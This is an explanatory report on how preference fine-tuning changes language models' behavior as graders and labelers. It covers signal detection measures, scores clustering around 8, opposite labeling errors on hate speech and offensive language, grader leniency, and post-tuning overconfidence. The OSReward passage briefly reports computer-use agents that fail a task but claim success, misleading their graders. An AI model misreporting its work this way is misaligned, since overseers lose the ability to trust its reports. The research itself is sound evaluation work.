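# How preference fine-tuning shifts a language model's judgments as grader or labeler

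## What does it mean for a grader's threshold to move?

Language models now do much of the grading and labeling that people once did. A model is a labeler when it assigns categories to data. It is a grader when it scores other models' answers, chooses the better of two answers, or supplies the reward signals that developers use to train new models.

Every grader that answers yes or no has a threshold, which is the amount of evidence it needs before it answers yes. Two human moderators may notice the same things in a post and still disagree on whether to remove it, because one of them is stricter. Most graders were first trained to predict text and then trained further to become assistants, and that further training can make them stricter or more lenient. A grader can become more reluctant to answer "harmful" while still telling harmful posts from harmless ones as well as before. This change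 is easy to miss because an accuracy score does not distinguish a shift in threshold from a change in the ability to tell the posts apart.

### Uses of graders

Social scientists use labelers to code more text than a team of readers could. Their finding is often a proportion, such as the share of posts that express hostility to a group, so a labeler that applies a label too often or too rarely changes the finding directly.

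*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a few standard formats for graders that evaluate other models. In pointwise scoring, the grader scores one answer, for example from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, accuracy and clarity. In pairwise comparison, it reads two answers and picks one. In reference-guided scoring, it also receives a reference answer, which helps on factual questions where the grader's knowledge may be unreliable.

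Developers also use such judgments in training, which is called AI feedback. For OLMo 2, an open model family, the developers had OpenAI's GPT-4o rate candidate answers on helpfulness, truthfulness, honesty and instruction-following. They averaged each answer's ratings, took the top answer as the preferred one and drew the rejected one from the rest (*2 OLMo 2 Furious*, 2025). A grader can also supply the reward during reinforcement learning, where a model generates answers and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. In one experiment in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), the reward for an answer was its average win rate against the other answers to the same prompt. This took roughly six times as long as training with a grader that scores answers one at a time.

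### The stages of training

Olmo 3, from the Allen Institute for AI, is a convenient example of how a modern model is made, because its developers published the data and a checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) for every stage. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the stages in order.

In pretraining, the first stage, the model learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, over as many as 5.9 trillion tokens of text. Two shorter stages follow, one on selected material such as mathematics and code and one on long documents. The result is the base model. Olmo 3's developers deliberately included some instructions and worked reasoning in the middle stage, so even this base model has been trained on text that resembles an assistant's. This matters when comparing a base model with its tuned version.

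Post-training is all the training after pretraining. It begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model imitates example answers. In preference fine-tuning, which comes next, the model learns from pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. Some developers train a separate reward model on the pairs and then train the language model to score higher on it, which is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Olmo 3 uses direct preference optimization (DPO), which skips the reward model and raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one.

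The preferences don't have to come from people. For the reasoning version of Olmo 3, the developers took the preferred answer from a large model, Qwen3 32B, and the rejected one from a much smaller model in the same family, without having anyone compare them. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) counts 125,000 such pairs in the Olmo 3 preference data it analyzes, and another 125,000 that a GPT model judged.

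The last stage is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which the model attempts problems whose answers a program can check. For example, a correct solution to a mathematics problem earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0. The name doesn't fully fit Olmo 3, which also trains on open-ended chat prompts at this stage. No program can check those answers, so Qwen3 32B reads each one and gives it a score between 0 and 1. Graders therefore influence both of the later stages. If their thresholds are off, the error can enter the next model, which may itself be used as a grader.

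Post-training is short by comparison. For the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model it took about 9 days, against about 47 for pretraining.

### Sensitivity and criterion

In the 1950s, radar engineers and psychologists developed signal detection theory, the theory needed to describe a moving threshold. It applies whenever an observer must sort cases into two classes using imperfect evidence. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) lists lie detection, medical diagnosis and jury verdicts among its uses.

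Suppose the task is to find harmful posts. The theory assumes that each post produces some amount of evidence of harm inside the observer. Harmful posts produce more on average, but the two classes overlap. The observer answers "harmful" whenever the evidence exceeds a fixed level, called the criterion. The hit rate H is the share of harmful posts that the observer labels harmful, and the false alarm rate F is the share of harmless posts that get the same label. The false benign rate, 1 − H, is the share of harmful posts that the observer labels harmless.

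Two numbers follow from these rates:

d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so that z(0.50) = 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. Sensitivity, d', is the distance between the two class means, in standard deviations. At d' = 0 the observer cannot tell the classes apart. The criterion, c, is the distance from the midpoint between the classes to the observer's threshold. It is positive when the observer is reluctant to answer "harmful" and negative when the observer is inclined to. Stanislaw and Todorov warn that some authors leave out the minus sign in the formula for c, which reverses what positive and negative values mean, so published values should be compared only after checking which convention each source uses.

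Sensitivity and threshold separate cleanly only if the evidence follows a normal curve with the same spread in both classes. If the spreads differ, d' changes when the threshold moves, even though the overlap between the classes stays the same. Yes/no answers alone can't reveal this problem, but graded answers can, because each step on a rating scale acts as another threshold. A ten-point scale gives nine pairs of hit and false alarm rates. Plotting the hit rates against the false alarm rates traces a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, and the area under it measures sensitivity without depending on any one threshold.

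In a pairwise comparison, an observer who must say which of two items is the signal only has to find the stronger one, so the observer doesn't need to set a criterion. A habit of favoring one position, such as the answer shown first, can still distort the choice.

### A worked example

Take 1,000 posts, 300 of them harmful, and a grader with d' = 2. The table shows the same grader at four thresholds.

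| Criterion c | Hit rate | False alarm rate | Share reported harmful | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 93% | 31% | 50% | 76% |
| 0 | 84% | 16% | 36% | 84% |
| +0.5 | 69% | 7% | 25% | 86% |
| +0.9 | 54% | 3% | 18% | 84% |

When c rises from 0 to +0.5, the grader misses 45 more harmful posts, and the false benign rate nearly doubles, from 16% to 31%. Accuracy still rises, because the grader also raises 64 fewer false alarms. Harmless posts outnumber harmful ones here, so this shift prevents more errors on harmless posts than it adds on harmful ones. With these proportions, accuracy peaks where c × d' equals the natural logarithm of 700/300, at c ≈ 0.42.

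The graders in the rows for 0 and +0.9 are both 84% accurate and have the same sensitivity, yet one reports twice as much harm as the other. A team that checked only accuracy before replacing the first with the second would see no reason for concern.

The correct threshold depends on how the grader is used, so it can't be read off the table. The neutral point, c = 0, overstates the amount of harm because the grader wrongly flags 16% of harmless posts, and most posts are harmless. To report the true rate of 30%, the grader needs a c of about 0.28. Where missing a threat is much worse than reviewing a post needlessly, the best threshold may well be negative. Most of the questions about training depend on whether the threshold has moved and whether anyone chose to move it.

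Real models show the same pattern. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, looked at a benchmark that tests whether a model calls an external tool when it should. Two small models, gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini, had balanced accuracies (the average of the accuracy on each class) of 0.65 and 0.64. Gemma rarely called the tool, even when it should have, while Phi called it on most examples, including many where it should not have. Balanced accuracy corrects for unequal class sizes, but it did not show this difference.

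Agreement with human coders has a similar weakness. *Not in My Backyard* (2025), which studies bias against homeless people, notes that a labeler can agree moderately with human coders while systematically overusing or underusing a category, so it also reports the gap between the model's rate and the human rate. The audit *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026) found biases in model annotators that materially distort estimates of how common something is.

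Comparing two graders by their default answers is also risky, since each default is one point on that grader's ROC curve, and possibly not a carefully chosen one. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) recommends asking every grader for a rating on a scale and applying the same threshold rule to all of them. This works even for commercial models that don't expose internal probabilities, although a grader that uses only a few values on the scale gives a coarse curve.

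### Calibration

Calibration is a different property. It is how closely a grader's stated confidence matches how often it is right. If a well-calibrated grader gives many answers with 80% confidence, about 80% of them should be correct. The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE), where zero is perfect. To compute it, an evaluator sorts the answers into bins by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the number of answers in its bin.

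A low ECE does not make a grader useful. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (Cacioli, 2026) compares two hypothetical models. One reports 90% confidence on every question and gets 90% right, so its ECE is near zero, but its confidence doesn't help anyone find the wrong answers. The other gets 80% right and reports 95% confidence when correct and 60% when wrong. Its ECE is worse, at 0.16, but anyone could use its confidence to pick out the errors. In the example of the 1,000 posts, a grader that gave every post a 30% chance of being harmful would be perfectly calibrated but have no sensitivity.

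The reverse case, a sensitive grader that is one-sided, is easiest to see in log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of one answer divided by that of the other, which is zero at 50:50. Under the equal-spread assumption, raising the criterion by some amount is the same as subtracting d' times that amount from the log-odds of "harmful" on every post. With d' = 2, raising the criterion by 0.5 subtracts 1, so a post that should get a 50% probability of "harmful" gets 27%. The order of the posts and the ROC curve stay the same because only the criterion has moved, and adding 1 back to every log-odds would undo the shift.

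Good calibration does not guarantee a correct count either. In the example, a perfectly calibrated grader that labels a post harmful when it assigns a probability of harm above 50% would have c = 0.42 and label 27% of posts harmful. Averaging its probabilities instead of counting its labels would give the true 30%.

### Language models as signal detectors

Cacioli had earlier applied the full framework to language models in a pre-registered study of 168,000 trials. Three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters answered 8,000 factual questions at seven settings of temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words. The evidence variable was the average log-probability the model gave to the tokens of its own answer, with correct answers as signal and incorrect ones as noise. The study therefore measured how well a model's confidence separates its own right answers from its wrong ones,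 not how well it grades others' work.

Temperature did not act as a pure threshold control, contrary to the hypothesis that it would work like changing the payoffs for a human observer, which makes them more or less willing to report a faint tone. For the base version of Llama 3 on one question set, raising the temperature from 0.1 to 2.0 moved the criterion, c, from −2.51 to −1.43, but the area under the ROC curve also rose, from 0.75 to 0.86, and accuracy on the questions fell. Cacioli's explanation is that a new temperature changes the answer itself, whereas the tone stays the same when the payoffs change. Instructions were not a pure threshold control either, since a prompt asking for caution barely moved the criterion, lowered sensitivity and led to some refusals.

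These figures need some care because Cacioli's follow-up found that the automatic scorer had missed 53% of one model's correct answers and 26% of another's, mostly because it failed to recognize correct answers inside longer sentences. With corrected labels, a fourth model and a different measure, changing the temperature between 0.3 and 1.0 hardly affected how informative confidence was for any model except the Llama 3 base model. The follow-up did not re-estimate the criterion, but it confirmed that the equal-spread assumption often fails, with the ratio of the two spreads ranging from 0.78 to 1.18 across models.

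Temperature is an even less suitable control for a grader that answers with a single word. It divides the log-odds by a constant, so the more probable answer stays more probable, and a higher temperature only makes the sampled labels noisier.

The first study also includes an exploratory comparison that bears more directly on training. Llama 3's base and instruction-tuned versions differed by only 0.055 in sensitivity but by 0.48 in criterion, with the tuned version more liberal. Cacioli interpreted this to mean that tuning changes how a model responds more than what it can discriminate. On the corrected labels, the sensitivities are still fairly close, at 1.47 for the base model and 1.35 for the tuned one. But this is one pair of models, and Dong and colleagues point out that the criterion in this design is measured on each model's own confidence scale, which makes comparisons between models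 uncertain.

The researchers instead used questions about physical situations, such as whether to run a humidifier in a very dry room, and a fixed rule to compute how strongly the facts favor "yes". Of the 21 models whose criterion they could determine with step-by-step reasoning off, 18 answered "yes" less often than the rule warranted. The researchers then reversed the wording for 16 models, so that "no" meant acting. In four of them, the apparent caution came mostly from a preference for the word "no". The other twelve remained reluctant to act whichever word meant acting.

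## Which way do tuned models err when they label and score?

Whether tuned models err toward leniency or strictness depends on the model, the task and the prompt. Most of the models Dong and colleagues tested needed too much evidence before they answered "yes", but graders and labelers as a group do not share that tendency. Some tuned models let offensive posts through, others flag harmless ones, and some give nearly every text the same good score.

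### Scores that pile up around 8

*Exploring the Effects of Alignment on Numerical Bias in Large Language Models* (Sato, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared the base and tuned versions of Gemma 7B, Mistral 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B. Each model used a scale from 0 to 9 to rate translations in seven language pairs, corrections of grammatical errors in English and Japanese, and the difficulty of words in nine languages. For every item, the researchers sampled ten answers, discarded any that were not numbers, moved out-of-range numbers to the nearest end of the scale, and averaged the results. They compared these averages with human ratings.

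On translation and grammar, the tuned models' scores clustered around 8. The distribution of human ratings differed between datasets, but the distribution of the tuned models' scores stayed much the same. The base models' scores were more varied.

The researchers measured the pile-up with kurtosis. They took each score's distance from the mean in standard deviations, raised it to the fourth power, averaged the results and subtracted 3. A normal curve has a kurtosis of 0, and flatter distributions have negative values. Kurtosis is very large when almost all scores are the same and a few lie far away. If 990 of 1,000 translations scored 8 and the other 10 scored 3, it would be about 95.

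The table gives selected results, where r is the correlation between the model's scores and the human ratings. An r of 1 would mean perfect agreement on which items are better and by how much.

| Task | Model | Kurtosis, base | Kurtosis, tuned | r, base | r, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–German translation | Gemma | 0.27 | 128.17 | 0.33 | 0.08 |
| English–German translation | Mistral | 0.41 | 52.92 | 0.11 | 0.20 |
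| Romanian–English translation | Llama 3 | 0.56 | −1.45 | 0.57 | 0.77 |
| Nepali–English translation | Gemma | −0.34 | 0.45 | 0.21 | 0.37 |
| English grammar correction | Llama 3 | 2.23 | 3.51 | 0.32 | 0.18 |
| English word difficulty | Llama 3 | −0.07 | −0.89 | 0.43 | 0.64 |

Gemma on English–German is the extreme case, where the correlation with human ratings fell from 0.33 to 0.08. After tuning, its scores distinguish better translations from worse ones far less well. Uniformly higher scoring cannot explain this drop, because adding two points to every score would leave the correlation unchanged.

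Most tuned models nevertheless agreed with humans better than their base versions did, with a higher correlation in 65 of the 76 combinations of model and dataset. The main exceptions were Gemma, which got worse on four of the seven language pairs, and Llama 3, which got worse on all three grammar datasets. Base models follow instructions poorly, and Sato and colleagues suggest that some of these models' varied scores may be close to random. Tuning fixes much of that problem, but the pile-up of scores offsets part of the gain.

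The pile-up is common but not universal. Kurtosis rose in 57 of the 76 combinations, including all 12 for grammar but only 15 of the 28 for translation. Tuned models with higher kurtosis tended to agree less with humans, with a correlation of −0.60 for both translation and grammar. Sato and colleagues therefore propose kurtosis as a rough guide for choosing a grader when no human ratings are available.

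Kurtosis is an imperfect guide because it doesn't show where on the scale the scores pile up or how well the grader assigned them. A grader that gave half of all texts a 2 and the other half an 8 would have the lowest possible kurtosis, −2, however badly it assigned the two scores. Averages of ten nearly random answers also tend to form a roughly normal curve, so a useless grader can have a kurtosis near 0.

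The effect on translation was weaker for Nepali and Sinhala, two languages with little training data, where the kurtosis of the tuned models' scores stayed between −1.13 and 1.97. Sato and colleagues suggest that this is because the tuning data contained less of these languages. The evidence for this explanation is weak, because Romanian has a similar range of kurtosis, and tuning raised Llama 3's kurtosis from 2.2 to 18.4 when the task was to rate the difficulty of Sinhala words.

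How often a model gives its most common score varies with the text. For each item, the researchers counted how many of the ten samples matched the model's most common score across the dataset. In translation, three of the four models repeated that score more on fluent text. In grammar correction, all four repeated it more when the correction had changed more of the sentence. These correlations were modest, none stronger than −0.34.

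The four developers have not disclosed all of their tuning data and methods, so the comparison measures the combined effect of every change between the base model and the finished assistant. Separating the effects of each stage requires comparing successive checkpoints, which this report covers later.

### Spreading the scores out again

Sato and colleagues tried three remedies on the tuned models, using the English–German translations and the English grammar corrections. One was raising the temperature, which made the sampled scores more varied and lowered the kurtosis, especially in the models whose scores were most clustered, but did not reliably make the scores more accurate. Of the four temperatures tested between 0.4 and 1.3, 1.0 gave the best correlation for Gemma and 0.7 gave the best for the other models. The researchers describe these as the models' default settings.

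They also reweighted the ten samples for each item. Each score's weight was how often humans give it divided by how often the model gives it. If a model answers 8 half the time and humans do a tenth of the time, an 8 gets a weight of 0.2 before the weights are scaled to sum to 1. Reweighting usually reduced the kurtosis, but its effect on accuracy was inconsistent. Llama 3's correlation rose from 0.35 to 0.38 on translation and fell from 0.18 to 0.02 on grammar, while Mistral's fell on translation and rose on grammar. The method also can't help where the problem is worst, because if all ten samples are 8, the weighted average is still 8.

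Changing the scoring range in the prompt worked best. On grammar, switching from a 0–9 scale to 1–5 cut Mistral's kurtosis from 8.5 to 2.0 and raised its correlation from 0.25 to 0.33. Correlation also rose for Llama 3 (0.18 to 0.25) and Gemma (0.43 to 0.45) but fell for Qwen (0.37 to 0.35). On translation, a 1–100 scale raised Gemma's correlation from 0.08 to 0.14, but Llama 3 and Qwen did best on the original 0–9 scale.

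Changing the range probably works better because temperature and reweighting only work with the answers a model already tends to give, whereas a new range changes which numbers it can choose from. A 1–5 scale, for example, rules out an 8. Even with the gains, the worst cases remain below the base models. Tuned Gemma reaches 0.14 on translation, far below base Gemma's 0.33, and tuned Llama 3 reaches 0.25 on grammar, below base Llama 3's 0.32. Sato and colleagues call the remedy heuristic because a team has to find the right range for each model and task by trial and error.

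Other researchers also find that the range matters, but they disagree on which range is best. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, had six models and 12 graduate students rate 150 items on three scales. They measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which, unlike the correlation in the table above, falls when one rater is consistently more generous than another. Overall agreement between models and humans was 0.853 on 0–5, 0.805 on 0–10 and 0.840 on 0–100, but 0–10 was the best scale for open-ended chat answers and 0–100 was best for judging whether two sentences mean the same thing. Raters could use fractions on every scale, so a shortage of values does not explain the differences.

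Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, had ten recent reasoning models rate the sentiment and toxicity of sentences. The models' ratings were closer to human ratings on scales of 0–1 and 0–100 than on scales of 1–7 and −3 to 3. The −3 to 3 scale led the models to overrate toxicity, probably because they treated zero as "neutral" rather than as the middle of the range.

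### Labels that err in opposite directions

The direction of a model's errors is easier to see when it assigns categories. In *Two Wrongs, No Right*, Varun Kotte tested three tuned 7-billion-parameter models (Zephyr, Mistral-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Instruct) on six tweet-labeling tasks: hate speech, offensive language, stance on abortion, sentiment, emotion and irony. Kotte used four prompts with each model. One gave only the task, one stressed safety and avoiding harm, one described the model as a deterministic classification function, and one asked for brief reasoning before the label.

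The table shows the errors on the two harmful-content tasks with the plain prompt. The last two columns show sensitivity and criterion, calculated from Kotte's error rates on the usual assumption of equal spreads.

| Task | Model | False benign rate | False alarm rate | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive language | Zephyr | 72.9% | 3.1% | 1.26 | +1.24 |
| Offensive language | Mistral | 31.2% | 16.5% | 1.46 | +0.24 |
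| Offensive language | Qwen | 26.3% | 18.1% | 1.55 | +0.14 |
| Hate speech | Zephyr | 31.6% | 23.9% | 1.19 | +0.12 |
| Hate speech | Mistral | 5.1% | 60.4% | 1.37 | −0.95 |
| Hate speech | Qwen | 6.5% | 53.3% | 1.43 | −0.80 |

Zephyr misses almost three quarters of the offensive tweets and hardly ever flags a harmless one, a pattern Kotte calls leniency bias. Mistral and Qwen make the opposite error on hate speech. They catch nearly all the hateful tweets but also flag more than half of the non-hateful ones (60.4% for Mistral), which Kotte calls overcorrection.

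The models differ much more in threshold than in sensitivity. All six values of d' lie between 1.19 and 1.55, while c ranges from −0.95 to +1.24. A single model's threshold also changes between tasks. Mistral leans slightly against labeling tweets offensive but strongly toward labeling them hateful, and Zephyr is very lenient on offensive language but barely lenient on hate speech. Testing either model on one of these tasks would therefore be a poor guide to its behavior on the other.

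All three models labeled too few tweets as against abortion. Human annotators labeled 67.5% of the tweets as against, 16.4% as in favor and 16.1% as neither. Zephyr labeled 27.9% as against, and Mistral and Qwen each labeled 43.9%. The models labeled most of the opposing tweets they missed as neutral, a pattern Kotte calls neutrality bias. A researcher using Zephyr's labels would report that a minority of the tweets were against abortion, when about two thirds were.

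At least two explanations are possible. The models may avoid attributing a strong position to someone, or they may fail to recognize a position that a tweet only implies. Label counts can't distinguish between these explanations, and the audit doesn't systematically analyze individual tweets. It also covers only 280 tweets on one political topic.

Changing the prompt did not reliably fix any of the three problems. The safety prompt lowered Mistral's estimate of opposition to abortion from 43.9% to 37.1%, while asking for reasoning raised it to 53.9%. That was the best result from any model, but it was still 13.6 points too low. Asking for reasoning also cut Zephyr's false benign rate on hate speech from 31.6% to 20.2%, but it slightly raised the rate for the other two models. Under every prompt, Mistral and Qwen labeled at least 65% of the hate-speech sample as hateful, when the true share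 was 43%.

The audit does not isolate the effect of preference fine-tuning. Zephyr went through heavy preference optimization, but the three models also differ in their base models, data and other post-training, and any of these differences could explain why Zephyr is lenient where the others are not. Kotte did not test the base versions. The audit does show that tuned models of the same size can make opposite errors on the same tweets.

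### A correct total from wrong labels

Zephyr labeled 43.0% of the 500 tweets in the hate-speech sample as hateful, which is exactly the true share, but about 136 of its labels were wrong. It missed about 68 of the 215 hateful tweets and wrongly flagged about 68 of the other 285, so the two kinds of error canceled out in the overall share.

The cancellation depended on the sample. Let p be the true share of hateful tweets, M the false benign rate and F the false alarm rate. The errors cancel when

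p × M = (1 − p) × F, or p = F / (F + M)

For Zephyr, p is 0.239 / (0.239 + 0.316), or 43%, and the sample happened to contain that share. If the error rates stayed the same, Zephyr would report 28% in a community where 10% of tweets were hateful and 60% in one where 80% were. A researcher who compared the two communities would find less than half of the real difference, even though Zephyr's total was right for the original sample.

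The same arithmetic applies to graders that mark answers right or wrong. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives an example in which a grader's raw score is too high when the true accuracy is below 75% and too low when it is above. A grader with one fixed pair of error rates can therefore overstate a weak model's accuracy and understate a strong one's. The error rates can also be used to recover the true accuracy from the raw score, as the later discussion of corrections explains.

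### Do graders say "correct" when in doubt?

Earlier research suggested that model graders lean towards approval. In *Judging the Judges*, Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024) had eleven tuned language models grade answers to 400 trivia questions. The answers came from nine models, some of which also served as graders, and each grader received reference answers. Human graders almost always agreed with one another, so ambiguous questions could explain little of the disagreement between models and humans.

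Thakur and colleagues estimated leniency by assuming that a grader reaches the right verdict with some probability and otherwise guesses, then estimating how often those guesses label an answer "correct". For seven of the eight graders they report, the figure was between 0.69 (GPT-4) and 0.99 (Llama 2 70B), where 0.5 would mean no bias either way. Llama 2 70B reached the right verdict without guessing 66% of the time, which implies that it accepted about a third of all wrong answers. They concluded that language models "tend to judge positively when in doubt", and small ones more than large ones.

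JudgeLM-7B, which its developers fine-tuned specifically for grading, was an exception, with a figure of 0.19. Under the same assumptions, it would reject about 26% of right answers and accept 6% of wrong ones. The graders that agreed best with humans also tended to wrongly reject more answers than they wrongly accepted. Even a lenient grader can do this if most of the answers are right, because it then has many more chances to reject a right answer than to accept a wrong one.

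Later work confirms the leniency on some tasks. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had 14 models check feedback that language models had written on 366 faulty student programs. Most graders accepted more than 96% of the valid comments but caught fewer than 25% of the invalid ones. Their overall accuracy was still high because only about 7.5% of the comments were invalid.

Gemini 2.5 Pro caught far more of the invalid comments, 53.5%, but it also accepted the smallest share of the valid ones, 83.8%. These rates give a d' of about 1.07. A hypothetical grader that accepted 96% of valid comments and caught 25% of invalid ones would have almost the same d', about 1.08. Gemini's advantage over such a grader in catching invalid comments would therefore come from a stricter threshold, not from a better ability to recognize bad feedback.

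Leniency is also the usual error when models check the work of agents that operate computers. In *OSReward*, Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 27 models read the records of 1,019 attempts at computer tasks and decide whether each had succeeded. Wrong acceptances outnumbered wrong rejections by three to one, and by about two to one among the strongest graders. Qwen3-VL-30B accepted 99.8% of the successful attempts but caught only 46.3% of the failures. A smaller group, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5, was strict. Haiku accepted 80.9% of the successes and caught 87.2% of the failures.

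The researchers traced much of this leniency to the agents' own accounts of their work. Removing the agents' written thoughts and actions from the records changed 22.7% of the verdicts, about three times as many as any change to the screenshots did. An agent that fails but reports success gives the grader misleading evidence. Part of the leniency in this setting therefore arises because the grader doesn't notice the failure, which a stricter threshold would not fully fix.

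The most recent test, also by Vaugrante and Hagendorff, revises the 2024 finding. Ten reasoning models checked 600 answers to very difficult questions against reference answers and were right 96.5% of the time on average. Of their errors, 68% were wrong answers marked correct, but the share ranged from 41% for GPT-5.6 Terra to 97% for Gemini 3.7 Flash. Gemini's figure may partly reflect a preference for answers from its own model family, because another Gemini model wrote them.

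Graders still seem to lean toward acceptance when the right verdict is in doubt. Wrong acceptances made up 78% of the errors on the 47 items where the graders disagreed most, but only 29% on the 124 items where they nearly all agreed, so most errors in the second group were rejections of right answers. The comparison is a little uncertain because the researchers took the majority verdict as the truth whenever at least 90% of the grader configurations agreed, and decided only the remaining items by hand.

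The prompt also had a large effect on the direction of error. Wrong acceptances made up 81% of errors with a minimal prompt and 52% with a long prompt that included detailed rules and examples. The long prompt removed about 81 wrong acceptances and added about 150 wrong rejections, while accuracy only fell from 96.6% to 96.0%. For a grader this accurate, a few paragraphs of instructions can shift the balance between the two kinds of error with little visible effect on accuracy.

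### Strict and lenient graders of the same work

A model can mark some essays too generously and others too harshly, and an average over all the essays could then show no bias. *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (2026) cites a finding by Wetzler and colleagues (2025) that machine marks for psychology essays were more lenient than instructors' marks on weak work and harsher on strong work. It also cites Lundgren (2024), who found that machine marks clustered in the middle of the scale. This resembles the pile-up around 8, except that the favored marks are in the middle.

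Graders also differ widely in overall severity. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) compared 12 models on 2,377 essays in two languages. On a scale of 0–1,000, the most lenient and the most severe were 219 points apart, yet every model's correlation with human marks was between 0.47 and 0.56. The models ranked essays about equally well and differed mainly in the marks they gave. In Vaugrante and Hagendorff's sentiment and toxicity ratings, switching models reversed the direction of the bias in 83% of comparisons.

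Tuned graders do not all err in the same direction, so a developer cannot correct them in advance by making every one stricter or more lenient. Even a correction based on measurement may not last. Sunkavalli compared older and newer versions of the same models in five cases, and severity changed in all five, by up to 133 points. A team that has adjusted for leniency in one version needs to measure leniency again when the provider replaces the model.

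## Does tuning make a grader overconfident?

Tuning usually makes a grader overconfident. A base model's probabilities tend to match how often it is right, and most researchers who have compared base and tuned models find that post-training pushes the probabilities too high. They disagree about which training stage is responsible. Most of the evidence comes from models answering questions rather than labeling or grading.

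Overconfidence and a shifted threshold are different errors, though a tuned grader can make both at once. In log-odds, a shifted threshold adds the same amount to every item, while overconfidence multiplies every item's log-odds by a number greater than 1. For example, a 70% probability that a post is harmful has log-odds of 0.85. Multiplying by 2.5 gives 2.12, or a probability of 89%. The grader labels the post harmful either way, so its hit rate and false alarm rate stay the same, but its confidence is too high.

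### Early reports

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, studied Anthropic's pretrained models of up to 52 billion parameters. The largest were well calibrated on a wide range of multiple-choice questions, as long as the prompt listed the options with letters. In a quick side experiment, versions trained with RLHF were badly calibrated. A single temperature of 2.5, which divides all the log-odds by 2.5, largely fixed this on three tests, so RLHF had mostly scaled up the log-odds in this case. The researchers warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort calibration in ways no temperature could repair.

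OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) described the same change on part of MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. The pretrained GPT-4 was highly calibrated, and post-training made its calibration significantly worse. The two versions scored about the same on multiple-choice exams, so lost knowledge probably doesn't explain the change.

Tuned models of that period still differed greatly in how well their confidence matched their accuracy. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) compared GPT-4 with GPT-3.5 on questions from the US medical licensing exam. When GPT-4 gave its answer a probability of about 96%, it was right 93% of the time. GPT-3.5 was right only 55% of the time at a similar probability.

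Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*, tried to find which training stage harms calibration. They fine-tuned LLaMA 7B on example answers from either Alpaca, which a GPT model wrote, or OpenAssistant, which volunteers wrote. Calibration generally got worse, and did so faster with Alpaca, whose answers are more alike. They then applied RLHF to the Alpaca-tuned model and found that calibration did not get significantly worse.

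That last result is weaker than it looks because the researchers used LoRA for RLHF, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. Their earlier fine-tuning experiments had shown that LoRA limits the damage to calibration. RLHF may have done little further damage because of LoRA, or because the Alpaca training had already done most of it.

### Confident errors in current models

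In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) counted the errors that models make with near certainty. They gave 22,267 factual questions, many about obscure people and works, to the base and tuned versions of five models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. A program checked each model's most probable answer against a list of accepted names. The researchers measured confidence as the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities, and they counted a wrong answer as a confident error if its confidence was at least 0.95.

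The base models each made between 38 and 104 confident errors, and the tuned models each made between 560 and 2,061. The table also shows the share of confident answers that were wrong, calculated from the researchers' counts.

| Model | Confident errors, base | Confident errors, tuned | Confident answers that were wrong, base | Confident answers that were wrong, tuned | ECE, base | ECE, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
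| Mistral 7B | 97 | 1,366 | 4% | 25% | 0.097 | 0.378 |
| Qwen3 8B | 50 | 1,768 | 3% | 26% | 0.042 | 0.400 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38 | 596 | 3% | 11% | 0.018 | 0.262 |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 56 | 560 | 3% | 11% | 0.017 | 0.264 |
| Qwen3 14B | 104 | 2,061 | 4% | 23% | 0.066 | 0.371 |

An answer given with at least 95% confidence should be wrong no more than 5% of the time, and the base models came close to that standard. The tuned models gave more confident answers, both right and wrong, but the number of wrong ones grew much faster. Mistral Nemo's expected calibration error, which measures the gap between confidence and accuracy, rose 15.5-fold. Faulty scoring explains little of this, because two annotators checked 500 of the confident errors and confirmed 493 as clearly false.

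The size of the increase is uncertain because the paper's tables are inconsistent. In the main table, Qwen3 8B makes 50 confident errors before tuning and 1,768 after, while a breakdown by dataset lists 92 and 924. Accuracy falls by 8 to 11 points after tuning in the main table but rises in the breakdown. In both, confident errors increase about tenfold or more for every model listed.

Some of the increase comes from the chat format, the markers that divide a conversation into turns. Huang and colleagues retested three tuned models with only the question and no markers. Confident errors fell by 47% for Mistral 7B, 59% for Qwen3 8B and 83% for Llama 3 8B, but all three models still made at least four times as many as their base versions. The researchers attribute most of the overconfidence to the changed weights, but most of Llama 3's added errors appeared only with the chat format. Its base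 model made 18 confident errors, while the tuned model made 108 without the format and 637 with it.

Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) ran a similar comparison on MMLU in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, using six pairs of Llama, Qwen and Gemma models. Tuning raised accuracy in all six pairs but also raised average ECE by 0.131. The chat format added only another 0.027. The format may matter less here because the model only chooses a letter, while in open questions the format can also change how the model words its answer.

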